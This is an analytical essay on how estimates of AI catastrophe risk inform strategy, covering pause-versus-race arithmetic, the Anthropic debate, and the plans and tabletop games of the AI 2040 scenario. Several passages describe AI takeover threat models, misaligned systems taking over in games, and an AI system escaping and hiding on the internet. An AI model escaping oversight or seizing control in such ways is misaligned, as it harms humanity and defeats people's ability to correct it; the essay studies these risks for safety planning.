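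Froolow advised funders to stop preparing for a middling risk and make separate plans for a safe world and a dangerous one. In the dangerous world, it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit. In the safe one, people could treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a massive response if something goes wrong. Froolow also advised spending more on finding out which world this is, and thought the most revealing question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. A homeowner is in a similar position if a bad electrician wired half the local houses, which have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the other half have a 1% chance. Finding out who wired the house would help the homeowner more than insuring against the average risk.

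This is good advice for large decisions. Suppose that, in the earlier example of worlds with risks of 1% and 99%, a ban on advanced AI would remove all the risk but have drawbacks equivalent to 20 percentage points of risk. A government that didn't know which world it was in should impose the ban, and would gain 30 points on average after subtracting the drawbacks. If it could find out first, it would impose the ban only in the dangerous world and gain 39.5 points on average. Finding out would hardly matter for a small safety project, because reducing the risk by a tenth of a bit removes about 0.07 points in either world.

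Froolow's figures are much weaker than the advice. Readers objected that the ordinary average is the right one for choosing bets. In one reader's example, you win a bet with a probability of either 1% or 49%, and you don't know which. Your real chance is 25%, so you should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down. Another reader noticed that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts put the risk above 35%. Those forecasts alone add almost 2.7 percentage points to the ordinary average, more than the headline 1.6%. Froolow defended the geometric mean but cared much more about the distribution than about either average.

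Randomly mixing respondents' answers also lowered the average. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are mixed at random at each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every artificial forecast includes at least one of the 10% answers. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.65% to 17.3%. The geometric mean rose only to 2.3%, but it was sensitive to outliers, and dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question brought it to around 7%. Other readers objected to modelling catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all go wrong, because such a model tends to produce low probabilities, and one with several routes to catastrophe would produce higher ones.

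Froolow measured how much people disagree, which is different from how uncertain each of them is about the world. Two respondents might both say 50%, one because they think survival depends on something like a coin flip, and the other because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. The survey would record the same answer for both, although extra work could be worth 25 times as much if the first respondent is right.

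A respondent who described the two worlds in full would still have to explain what separates them. Suppose someone thinks there is a three-quarters chance that the situation is hopeless. If that is because of a fact about how minds work, nobody can change it. But one of Froolow's readers pointed out that it might be because careless developers with no safety staff will be able to build advanced AI. In that case, a policy that keeps the technology out of their hands could turn a hopeless world into a safe one, so people could reduce the three-quarters chance.

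## Does it show which danger to address, or whether an action helps or harms?

Keeping advanced AI away from careless developers would prevent a catastrophe if those developers are the danger. It would do little if even the most careful company would build a system that nobody can control. A forecaster might put the overall probability of catastrophe at 75% in either case. To choose a remedy, people need to know how they expect a catastrophe to happen, and why they expect to avoid it if they do.

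### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the possible futures by how humanity survives. The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
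- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The paper's time horizon is a few thousand years. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include a world where AI governs but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

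Each of the four ways of surviving is a layer of protection, and one working layer is enough. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

One of the paper's imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chances of working, in the order of the list. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A "ban fan" who swapped two of these figures, giving a ban a 50% chance and alignment 20%, would get the same result.

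The two fans have reason to spend their money differently. Raising the chance that alignment works by one percentage point lowers the alignment fan's total by 0.43 points, while raising the chance of a ban by the same amount lowers it by 0.27. For the ban fan, the figures are reversed. If a point costs the same everywhere, both should strengthen the layer they already trust most, because the other layers are weaker and so more likely to all fail, which is when that layer is needed.

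This preference isn't very strong, though. If a ban were just 1.6 times as easy to influence as alignment, someone who favors alignment would be indifferent between them. And if a project removes a fixed share of a layer's chance of failing, it lowers the total probability of catastrophe by the same share, whichever layer it strengthens. Cappelen and colleagues say the best strategy depends on which survival stories are likely and how much people can change the chances of each.

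The four stories also call for different work. If a technical plateau is coming, safety researchers can turn from extinction to lesser harms such as misinformation. Oversight requires tools that detect when an AI system is lying, and off switches that work. Alignment requires technical research, and may also be a reason to treat AI systems well and even give them rights, so that they have less cause to fight people for control. The philosophers also suggest investing in space, which could reduce competition for resources.

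The paper's most likely routes to a ban include an accident that frightens governments into agreeing to one. People who put their hopes in a ban should therefore prepare to make the most of accidents. They may also prefer holding companies liable after their systems do harm to licensing those systems in advance, because licensing is better at preventing the accidents that could lead to a ban.

### The accident that didn't happen

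The philosophers tell a story to show how preventing accidents might do harm. In 2030, safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. In 2040, a company releases a stronger system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The safety technology strengthened one layer (oversight) and weakened another (the ban). Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a person was relying on each layer. Suppose a project cuts the chance that oversight fails from 60% to 54%, but makes a ban a quarter less likely by preventing accidents. The alignment fan and the ban fan both start with a total risk of 21.6%, but their figures give different answers about whether the project helps. For the alignment fan, the chance of a ban falls from 20% to 15%, and the total risk falls to 20.7%. For the ban fan,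 the chance of a ban falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the total risk rises to 24.3%.

It is hard to know how large this effect would be. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. For an accident to lead to a ban, people would have to clearly blame the AI system and believe that no small adjustment would have prevented the accident. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years, and no past reaction to an accident has lasted that long.

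The philosophers don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident spares its victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban. Their argument seems to support planning for the aftermath of an accident much more strongly than it supports preventing fewer accidents.

### Who should support a pause?

An action's sign is whether it lowers or raises, on balance, the probability of catastrophe. Many actions lower one risk and raise another, so their sign isn't obvious.

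Suppose a leading AI company considers a pause. Let m be the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The pause would give researchers time to remove 30% of m. It would also let a less careful rival catch up, which would add three percentage points of risk. The pause therefore lowers the total risk by

0.3 × m − 3 percentage points

This is zero when m is 10%. The pause helps if misalignment risk is higher than that and harms if it is lower.

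Now take two people who both put the overall probability at 25%. Dana worries mostly about misalignment, and Eli mostly about misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. (Adding the risks like this assumes that they never occur in the same future.)

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Total without the pause | Total with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 5% | 25% | 22% |
| Eli | 5% | 20% | 25% | 26.5% |

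Dana should support the pause and Eli should oppose it. The total probability settles the question only if it is low enough. Someone who puts all the risks together at 8% can't put misalignment above 10%, but most of a high total may come from misuse.

The 10% threshold comes from dividing the risk that the pause adds by the share of m that it removes, so it moves if either estimate changes:

| Share of misalignment risk removed | Rival adds 1 point | Rival adds 3 points | Rival adds 6 points |
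|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who agree that misalignment risk is 15% can still disagree about the pause, because one thinks the rival is far behind and the other thinks it is close.

The example also assumes that the rival adds three points whatever m is. But if alignment is hard, it is hard for the rival too. Suppose the rival instead adds 12% of m. The pause then lowers the risk by 0.3 × m − 0.12 × m, or 0.18 × m, so it helps at any level of misalignment risk. If the rival adds 40% of m, the pause harms at any level. The level of misalignment risk determines whether the pause helps or harms only if the harm from the pause doesn't grow in proportion to that risk, for example when the main worry is that the rival would misuse AI.

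### Shulman on racing and delay

In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Carl Shulman argued that estimates of the risk matter for setting budgets and "even more crucially" for working out whether interventions help or harm.

Shulman's main example is a race to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A government has a reason to race if it fears what a hostile country would do with AGI, and a reason to slow down if it fears an accidental catastrophe. He expects the relative size of the two dangers to affect how much risk companies and governments accept, and how long they delay a release for safety testing.

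Shulman also quoted Karnofsky, who thinks the difficulty of alignment should determine what funders do. If funders had good arguments that alignment will be very hard, they could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and getting countries to cooperate. If they had good arguments that it won't be, they could help the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely, partly by speeding up their AI development. Speeding up development is close to the opposite of what funders would want if alignment were very hard.

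The post's author, harsimony, answered that a risk above 1% is enough to show whether actions help or harm, because in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious. But it isn't always clear which option is the cautious one. Eli puts misalignment risk at 5%, above harsimony's 1%, and the pause still makes Eli's total worse.

Shulman is right that the level of a risk can determine whether an action helps or harms. But a government needs to know the level of each separate danger, and an overall probability adds them together. Shulman's own comment refers to the "relative magnitude" of accidents and unwelcome use. The government also needs to know how racing would change each risk. Suppose racing would lower the risk of unwelcome use from 10% to 6% but raise the risk of an accident by half. Racing then helps if the accident risk starts below 8% and harms if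 it starts higher.

A forum question, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, complains that Shulman gave no thresholds such as "race if p(doom) is below 2%, and definitely don't if it is above 10%". The questioner also couldn't tell whether Joe Carlsmith had changed any of his recommendations when he raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10%. The complaint is reasonable, but no single threshold could work for every action, because each action affects the dangers differently. Carlsmith was estimating the probability that people permanently lose power to AI systems, which is close to m in the pause example. Raising it from 5% to above 10% would reverse whether that pause helps or harms, but might not change the answer for a different pause.

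Real policy debates have the same structure. *Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings that AI safety work can backfire, includes a 2025 conversation between the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. Toner said some people who worry about losing control of AI would like only a few companies to develop it, because a few companies can coordinate more easily and are easier to regulate. But she warned that this would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands, which has gone badly in the past.

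Wiblin thought the right policy depends sensitively on which danger is greater, and noted that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from one in 1,000 to one in two. Suppose that concentrating AI in a few companies removes a fifth of that risk but adds two percentage points of risk that somebody seizes power. Concentration then lowers the total risk by eight points if the chance of losing control is one in two, but raises it by almost two if the chance is one in 1,000. As Shulman says, a better estimate of loss-of-control risk would be very valuable here. A better estimate of p(doom) might not be, since someone's p(doom) could be high because they expect somebody to seize power.

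### Has Anthropic helped or harmed?

The dispute over Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether a real action helps or harms. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. People who worry about AI have argued ever since about whether founding it made the world safer.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he was joining Anthropic after nearly seven years at a grantmaker. He thinks AI companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models for signs of danger, setting good standards for the industry and giving governments credible evidence of the risks. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefit outweighs its part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines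 it without Anthropic.

Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier led the work at OpenAI that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT, and had published results that encouraged other companies to build larger models. Critics think this brought powerful AI years closer, and that starting another competitor then made the race worse. They don't think the founders' safety research has made up for the lost time. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Schmied still gives the field about a 60% chance of having done more good than harm overall, but isn't very confident in that figure.

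Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's defenders compare today's world with one where OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the race without a more safety-minded rival, not with one where nobody races. One critic guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar, Anthropic does 75. On those figures, a dollar invested in Anthropic does 25 units of good if it would otherwise have gone to an average AI company, and 75 units of harm if it would have stayed out of AI. To expect no net harm, an investor would need to be at least 75% sure that the money would otherwise have gone to an average AI company. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty with his own thought experiment, which has to account for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

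Two people can both have a high p(doom) and still disagree about whether Anthropic helps or harms. Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He would like the world to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know much more about how to do it safely. Many of the company's critics would agree with all of this, but they disagree with him about how much Anthropic sped up its competitors and how much its safety work is worth. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

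A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Safety researchers developed it as a step toward alignment, but it also made chatbots much more useful as products. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defends his work on the method from 2017 to 2020 and rejects arguments that such research did more harm than good. But he doesn't think every improvement to the method counts as progress on alignment.

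### Small chances of causing a catastrophe

In Thornley's story about God's coin, the stranger either makes the coin land heads or does nothing. A reader objected that AI safety isn't like that, because a small chance of averting catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one. Most people in the field think that some respected projects are raising the risk, the reader added, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that people should take both chances into account. The marginal effect of one person's work is then

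d = chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one

It is easy to think of ways to cause an AI catastrophe by accident. In an October 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky used alignment research as an example because it seems so harmless. A promising technique might draw people away from another that would have worked, convince companies that they have solved the problem when they haven't, or help a small group control AI systems well enough to seize power.

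*Quotes* reproduces a related argument by the programmer Wei Dai. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders, who are unlikely to release a system until somebody solves them, while others are hard for leaders to see or understand. Solving an obvious problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones, so it could raise the total risk. This argument depends on leaders waiting. If they would release the system anyway, solving the obvious problems helps.

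Uncertainty about whether a project will help or harm can greatly reduce its value. Suppose a project has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether a catastrophe happens. If it could only help, d would be one in 100,000. If it is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to harm in the cases where it matters, d is a fifth as large (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). At 51% and 49%, d is only a fiftieth as large. Wiblin suggested that some safety work might reach 60/40 when judged by its effects over the next few decades. For effects on the very long-term future, Karnofsky thinks the true odds are closer to 50/50 than 51/49 is.

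Karnofsky still considers AI safety a great cause to work in, which is consistent because a fiftieth of a very large benefit can be worth having. But he tells people who want to be confident of doing good to consider global poverty or farm animal welfare, where results are likely to be smaller but more reliable. A factor of 50 could easily make those causes the better choice even for someone who cares only about expected value.

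Whether a project lowers the risk on average depends on the sizes of the possible help and harm as well as their odds. A project with a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 49% chance of raising it by half a point lowers it by about 0.27 points on average. A project with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by two points will probably help, but it raises the risk by 0.2 points on average.

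The overall probability matters somewhat for large gambles, because a risk can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. Suppose a scheme is equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival. If the risk is 99%, the scheme raises the chance of survival to about 2% or lowers it to about 0.5%, an average gain of about 0.24 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the same scheme lowers the chance of survival by about 0.24 points on average. So a person who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed has some reason to accept gambles that an optimist should refuse. But the advantage is small, and at a risk of 99% it disappears once the chance of backfiring exceeds about two thirds.

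*Quotes* is more skeptical that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to tell which are larger on average, especially when people haven't yet thought of all of them. This is a serious problem for projects near 50/50. Suppose a project's possible help and harm are about equal in size. If its chance of helping could reasonably be anything from 49% to 51%, whether it helps on average depends on which estimate one chooses. The problem is less serious if the reasonable range is 55% to 65%, because the project helps on average throughout that range.

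When people don't know whether an action would raise or lower the risk, they have a reason to find out more before they act, if they can. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one. A funder who has to decide now can expect the project to lower the risk by 0.02 points. A funder who could first learn which it would do, and funded it only if it would help, could expect to lower the risk by 0.51 points, about 25 times as much.

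## What do estimates made separately for each plan add?

When someone gives a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to slow AI development, listeners may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. If enough powerful people believe this, the slowdown that the estimate assumed won't happen.

In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one critic called talk of an overall probability of catastrophe fatalistic, because it treats people's choices as something to predict, like the weather. This is a particular problem when people base their choices on what they expect others to do. Suppose the United States and China would each slow down only if it thought the other probably would too, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down and 40% if both race. A forecast of 10% is correct if everyone expects caution, because both countries then slow down, and a forecast of 40% is correct if everyone expects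 a race. We can't learn which forecast is better by studying AI, because each becomes correct if people believe it. A president who announces that China will never slow down helps to cause the race that carries the 40% risk. The separate estimates for a slowdown and a race are correct whatever people expect.

Commenters replied that people can forecast things they influence, as long as the forecast includes what they expect to do. One gave the example of a school football captain whose team has to play professionals. The captain can train hard and look for clever tactics without expecting to win. Another pointed out that almost nobody's choices noticeably change the overall probability of catastrophe.

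The critic answered that people act as members of countries, professions and movements. When someone decides that speaking up is pointless, many others who reason the same way usually decide so too. A commenter doubted that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to matter much. But people can also organize, and together achieve what one person acting alone could not. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter.

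Presidents and the heads of AI companies can change the risk much more, so a separate estimate for each choice is most useful to them.

### The plans in *AI 2040*

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has published estimates of this kind. Its *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the work, describes spreading development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

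In a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans", another of the authors, Eli Lifland, estimated how Plan A and its main alternatives would turn out if people attempted them from early 2029. One of his questions was whether humanity would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. Five of the scenario's six authors also gave their odds that each plan will happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports these figures:

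| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and make AI research public | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI program and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
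| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S would halt the development of more capable AI for at least a few years. The table has no figures for it, although the authors think it might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect a complete halt to break down eventually and lead to another dangerous race. The published figures therefore can't help anyone choose between Plan A and its closest competitor.

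Plan A looks so much safer than a race mainly because it allows more time. Lifland expects it to leave about six years between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over, compared with about one year in a race. Researchers would put in a million years of safety work instead of 200. That is about 12 doublings of effort, but the odds of avoiding a takeover double slightly less than three times, from 1 to 3 to about 2.6 to 1. If effort were the only difference between the plans, each doubling of effort would add about a quarter of a bit, or a quarter of a doubling, to the odds. So even people who accept Lifland's figures should not expect a small increase in safety research to achieve much by itself.

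Avoiding an AI takeover doesn't guarantee a great future, because a small group might still use AI to seize power. Lifland's estimates imply a 58% chance of a great future if Plan A avoids a takeover, but only a 40% chance if a race avoids one. He seems to think Plan A's slowdown would reduce other dangers too.

Separate estimates also show where people disagree. The authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, the slowdown. For a race, they range from Kokotajlo's 10% to the 55% given by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and another of the scenario's authors. So they nearly agree about how safe a slowdown would be but disagree greatly about a race. By these figures, replacing a race with a slowdown would cut the risk by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. If the two compared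 only their overall probabilities, they might not discover that they disagree mainly about the race.

### Changing the plan or improving it

People can lower the total risk by making a safer plan more likely, or by making one of the plans safer. If a campaign moves some probability from a race to a slowdown, then

cut in total risk = probability moved × (risk in a race − risk in a slowdown)

If a research program makes one of the plans safer, then

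cut in total risk = chance of that plan × cut in its risk

Lifland estimates the risk of takeover at 75% in a race and 28% in a slowdown. Making a race one percentage point less likely and a slowdown one point more likely therefore lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points. If a race is 40% likely, reducing the risk within a race by five points lowers the overall risk by two points.

The next table compares all the plans. The chances are invented, but each falls within the range the authors gave. The last two columns show how many points each change takes off the total risk.

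| Plan | Chance that it happens | Risk of takeover | Making this plan five points safer | Moving one point of probability to it from a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 10% | 28% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| B, sabotage | 12% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C+, domestic regulation | 20% | 55% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| C, company-led slowdown | 18% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D, race | 40% | 75% | 2.0 | – |

A forecaster with these figures would put the overall probability of takeover at about 61%. If diplomats raised the chance of a verified slowdown from 10% to 20%, and the chance of a race fell by the same 10 percentage points, the overall probability would fall only to about 56%. Someone who saw only the overall probability might not realize how much the diplomats had achieved.

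Nine months before *AI 2040* came out, Greenblatt (2025) made a similar comparison in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranking five plans by how much political will they need. Plan A uses strong international cooperation to gain ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power and little support from the company's leaders. In Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

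The letters don't mean quite the same thing in the two comparisons. Greenblatt's 75% is for a scenario with almost no effort on safety, while Lifland's 75% is for a race in which companies spend something on it. The estimates for the best plan differ even more. Every *AI 2040* author who gave an estimate, including Greenblatt, put the risk of takeover under their Plan A at 19% or higher. Either Greenblatt had become more worried since 2025 or the two versions of Plan A differ in some important way.

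Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, although these are far from the safest. This can make sense because Plans C+, C and D together have a 78% chance of happening in the table above. A technique that made all three five points safer would lower the total risk by 3.9 points, while making Plan A five points safer would lower it by half a point. To match that 3.9-point reduction, campaigners would have to move more than eight points of probability from a race to a verified slowdown, nearly doubling the slowdown's chance of happening. Greenblatt also stressed the role of people inside AI companies, who would have to do most of the work in these futures. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* similarly recommends planning for several possible futures and treats the most likely ones as the most important.

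The arithmetic leaves out what each change costs, so it doesn't show that campaigning for a slowdown is a waste of money. Suppose $50 million of campaigning would move one point of probability from a race to a slowdown, and $50 million of research would make a race half a point safer. The campaign would lower the total risk by 0.47 points and the research by 0.2. If the research would instead make a race two points safer, it would lower the total by 0.8 points, making it the better choice. The two lower the risk equally when the research makes a race about 1.2 points safer for each point of probability the campaign moves.

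Nobody knows how much campaigning it takes to shift a plan's probability by one percentage point, and the answer depends partly on what people believe. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger TheZvi answers the common objection that the scenario is never going to happen with "Not with that attitude." He is partly right. If everybody who heard that Plan A has a 3–15% chance gave up on it and worked on making a race safer instead, its chance would fall further. But a better attitude can't make China accept a deal, and Yudkowsky's warning against building every plan on one long shot applies here too.

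Whether it is reasonable to take the odds of each plan being adopted as given also depends on who is using them. A student choosing a career reasonably can, because the student can't do much about whether the world races. But a president who asked how likely the United States was to propose a slowdown would be asking for a forecast of the president's own decision. It would make more sense for the president to compare the estimates of 72% and 25%, then ask whether China would agree to a slowdown.

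People also don't have to settle on one plan from the start. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In the table, moving a point of probability from a race to domestic regulation lowers the total risk by only 0.20 points. If one in four of those futures went on to an international slowdown as safe as Plan A, the same shift would lower the risk by about 0.27 points. Domestic regulation could still be the better use of effort if it were much easier to achieve than Plan A.

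### How well people carry out a plan

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He and his coauthors disagree about several of the figures. For their short Plan C scenario, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland at about 50% and Greenblatt at about 20%. They agree more closely about Plan A, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they spent a year working on the same scenario and probably share many assumptions.

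An estimate for one plan is also an average, because people can carry out the same plan well or badly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, estimates the chance of a great future under two kinds of ten-year slowdown. The chance is 95% if governments follow the scenario's path and do it well, and 50% if they simply impose harsh limits on computing power, with no exceptions for safety research. With no slowdown, it is 20%. By these estimates, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and doing it well adds another 45. An official already in charge of running the slowdown needs to know this difference, which Lifland's 42% for Plan A as a whole doesn't show.

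The same author warns that a badly run slowdown might do harm. It could use up the political will for a better one while the world keeps building data centers. If the slowdown agreement then collapsed, companies would race with more computing power than before it, leaving less time to notice and fix problems.

Something like this has happened in the AI Futures Project's tabletop games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. 80,000 Hours reports that the project has run about 100 of them. In about ten, the organizers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them the players restricted computing power without checking what companies were using it for. Alignment research made little progress for several years, then a new US administration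 removed the restrictions and misaligned AI systems took over.

### Do safer worlds choose safer plans?

Lifland estimates that the risk of takeover is 47 percentage points lower in a verified slowdown than in a race. Each of the two estimates is a conditional probability, the probability of takeover given that people attempt the plan. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown needs to know its causal effect, which is how much it would lower the risk in a world that would otherwise have raced. That effect may differ from 47 points because the worlds that choose a slowdown may be safer for other reasons. For example, a government wise enough to negotiate a slowdown might also have managed a race better than most.

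To see how large the difference could be, imagine 1,000 possible worlds. In 200 of them governments are cooperative, and in 800 they are hostile. Cooperative governments agree on a slowdown in 40% of their worlds, and hostile ones in only 2.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Governments | Takeovers with a slowdown | Takeovers without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 16 of 80 worlds (20%) | 48 of 120 worlds (40%) |
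| Hostile | 12 of 20 worlds (60%) | 624 of 780 worlds (80%) |
| All | 28 of 100 worlds (28%) | 672 of 900 worlds (75%) |

The bottom row matches Lifland's estimates for a verified slowdown and a race. But a slowdown lowers the risk by only 20 points, whichever kind of government a world has. The other 27 points of the gap between the two estimates arise because most slowdowns happen in cooperative worlds, which are safer even without a slowdown.

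If the real world were like this, moving one point of probability from a race to a slowdown would lower the total risk by 0.20 points instead of 0.47. Campaigners would then have to move ten points, rather than slightly more than four, to lower the total risk as much as making a race five points safer, assuming a race is 40% likely. The case for Greenblatt's advice would be considerably stronger.

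It is hard to tell how much this affects Lifland's figures. He was estimating what would happen if people attempted each plan, but it is difficult to imagine a US president attempting Plan A without imagining an unusually capable president. The scenario encourages this. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that its America is "blessed with some extra foresight and determination, and makes only good choices". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says its authors wish they had better separated their predictions from their recommendations. Still, Lifland doesn't seem to assume perfect decisions, since he leaves a 28% chance of takeover even under Plan A.

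The bias could also run the other way. Governments may agree to slow down only after something terrifying happens, so the worlds with a slowdown would be those where AI had proved especially hard to control. Comparing them with other worlds would make a slowdown look less useful than it is, just as comparing death rates among patients and people at home makes hospitals look dangerous. Kokotajlo recalls about four games in which countries agreed to shut down AI development because an AI system had escaped and was hiding on the internet.

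The games that begin with an agreement avoid some of this problem, because the organizers impose the agreement and it doesn't depend on unusually wise players or an early disaster. The better results in those games are therefore weak evidence that a slowdown itself reduces the risk. The evidence is weak because there have been only about ten such games, and the people who ran them also designed the plan.

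Even the average causal effect of a slowdown may overstate how much campaigning for one lowers the risk. A campaign makes a difference only where an agreement would otherwise narrowly fail, and an agreement that reluctant governments only just accept may be less likely to last. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, another of the scenario's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. If the chance is higher for agreements that barely pass, campaigning for one lowers the risk by less than the average slowdown does. Campaigners could lower the risk further by also working to make the agreement last.

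## What does the level of risk still settle?

Lifland estimates that replacing a race with a verified slowdown would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 47 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk in a race at 1% can't accept that estimate, because a slowdown could lower that risk by at most one point. The level of risk limits how much any action can reduce it, and so affects how much people should give up for that reduction.

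### A ceiling on the benefit

No action can remove more risk than there is. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the action, its marginal effect d is at most p, and its benefit is at most p × V, where V is again the value of escaping catastrophe. At a risk of 0.1%, a perfect solution to every danger from AI would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An international agreement with downsides equal to 0.002V would be a mistake however well it worked. At a risk of 10%, the same agreement would be worthwhile if it removed more than a fiftieth of the risk.

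The overall probability of catastrophe, p, drops out of the calculation only once we know d, the amount by which an action reduces it, and a low p limits how large d can be. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should reject a claim that some project will cut the risk by a full percentage point, without looking at the project.

A low total risk can also cast doubt on claims to reduce it by much less than the total. Suppose a researcher claims a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is 0.001 percentage points. If the total risk is 0.1%, that one person would be removing a hundredth of it, which is hard to believe. If the total is 50%, the researcher would be removing a fifty-thousandth of it, which is at least possible.

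A measure can't remove more risk than exists, so a low risk can show that an expensive measure isn't worth its cost. A high risk isn't enough to justify the measure, because it might not reduce the risk at all.

An overall probability can't serve as a ceiling on how much an action would reduce the risk if it already assumes that somebody will take the action. Suppose the forecaster who put the risk at 5% with strict limits and 30% without them were 99% sure of an agreement to impose them. The overall probability would be 5.25%, but the limits would still reduce the risk by 25 percentage points. For a project that nobody is counting on, the overall probability is almost the same as the risk without the project, so it can still serve as a rough ceiling.

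### Shulman's trade

Shulman wrote in the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* that he would "happily accept" robust and broadly credible estimates of the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. He thinks such estimates help show whether an action does good or harm and are critical for setting budgets across causes.

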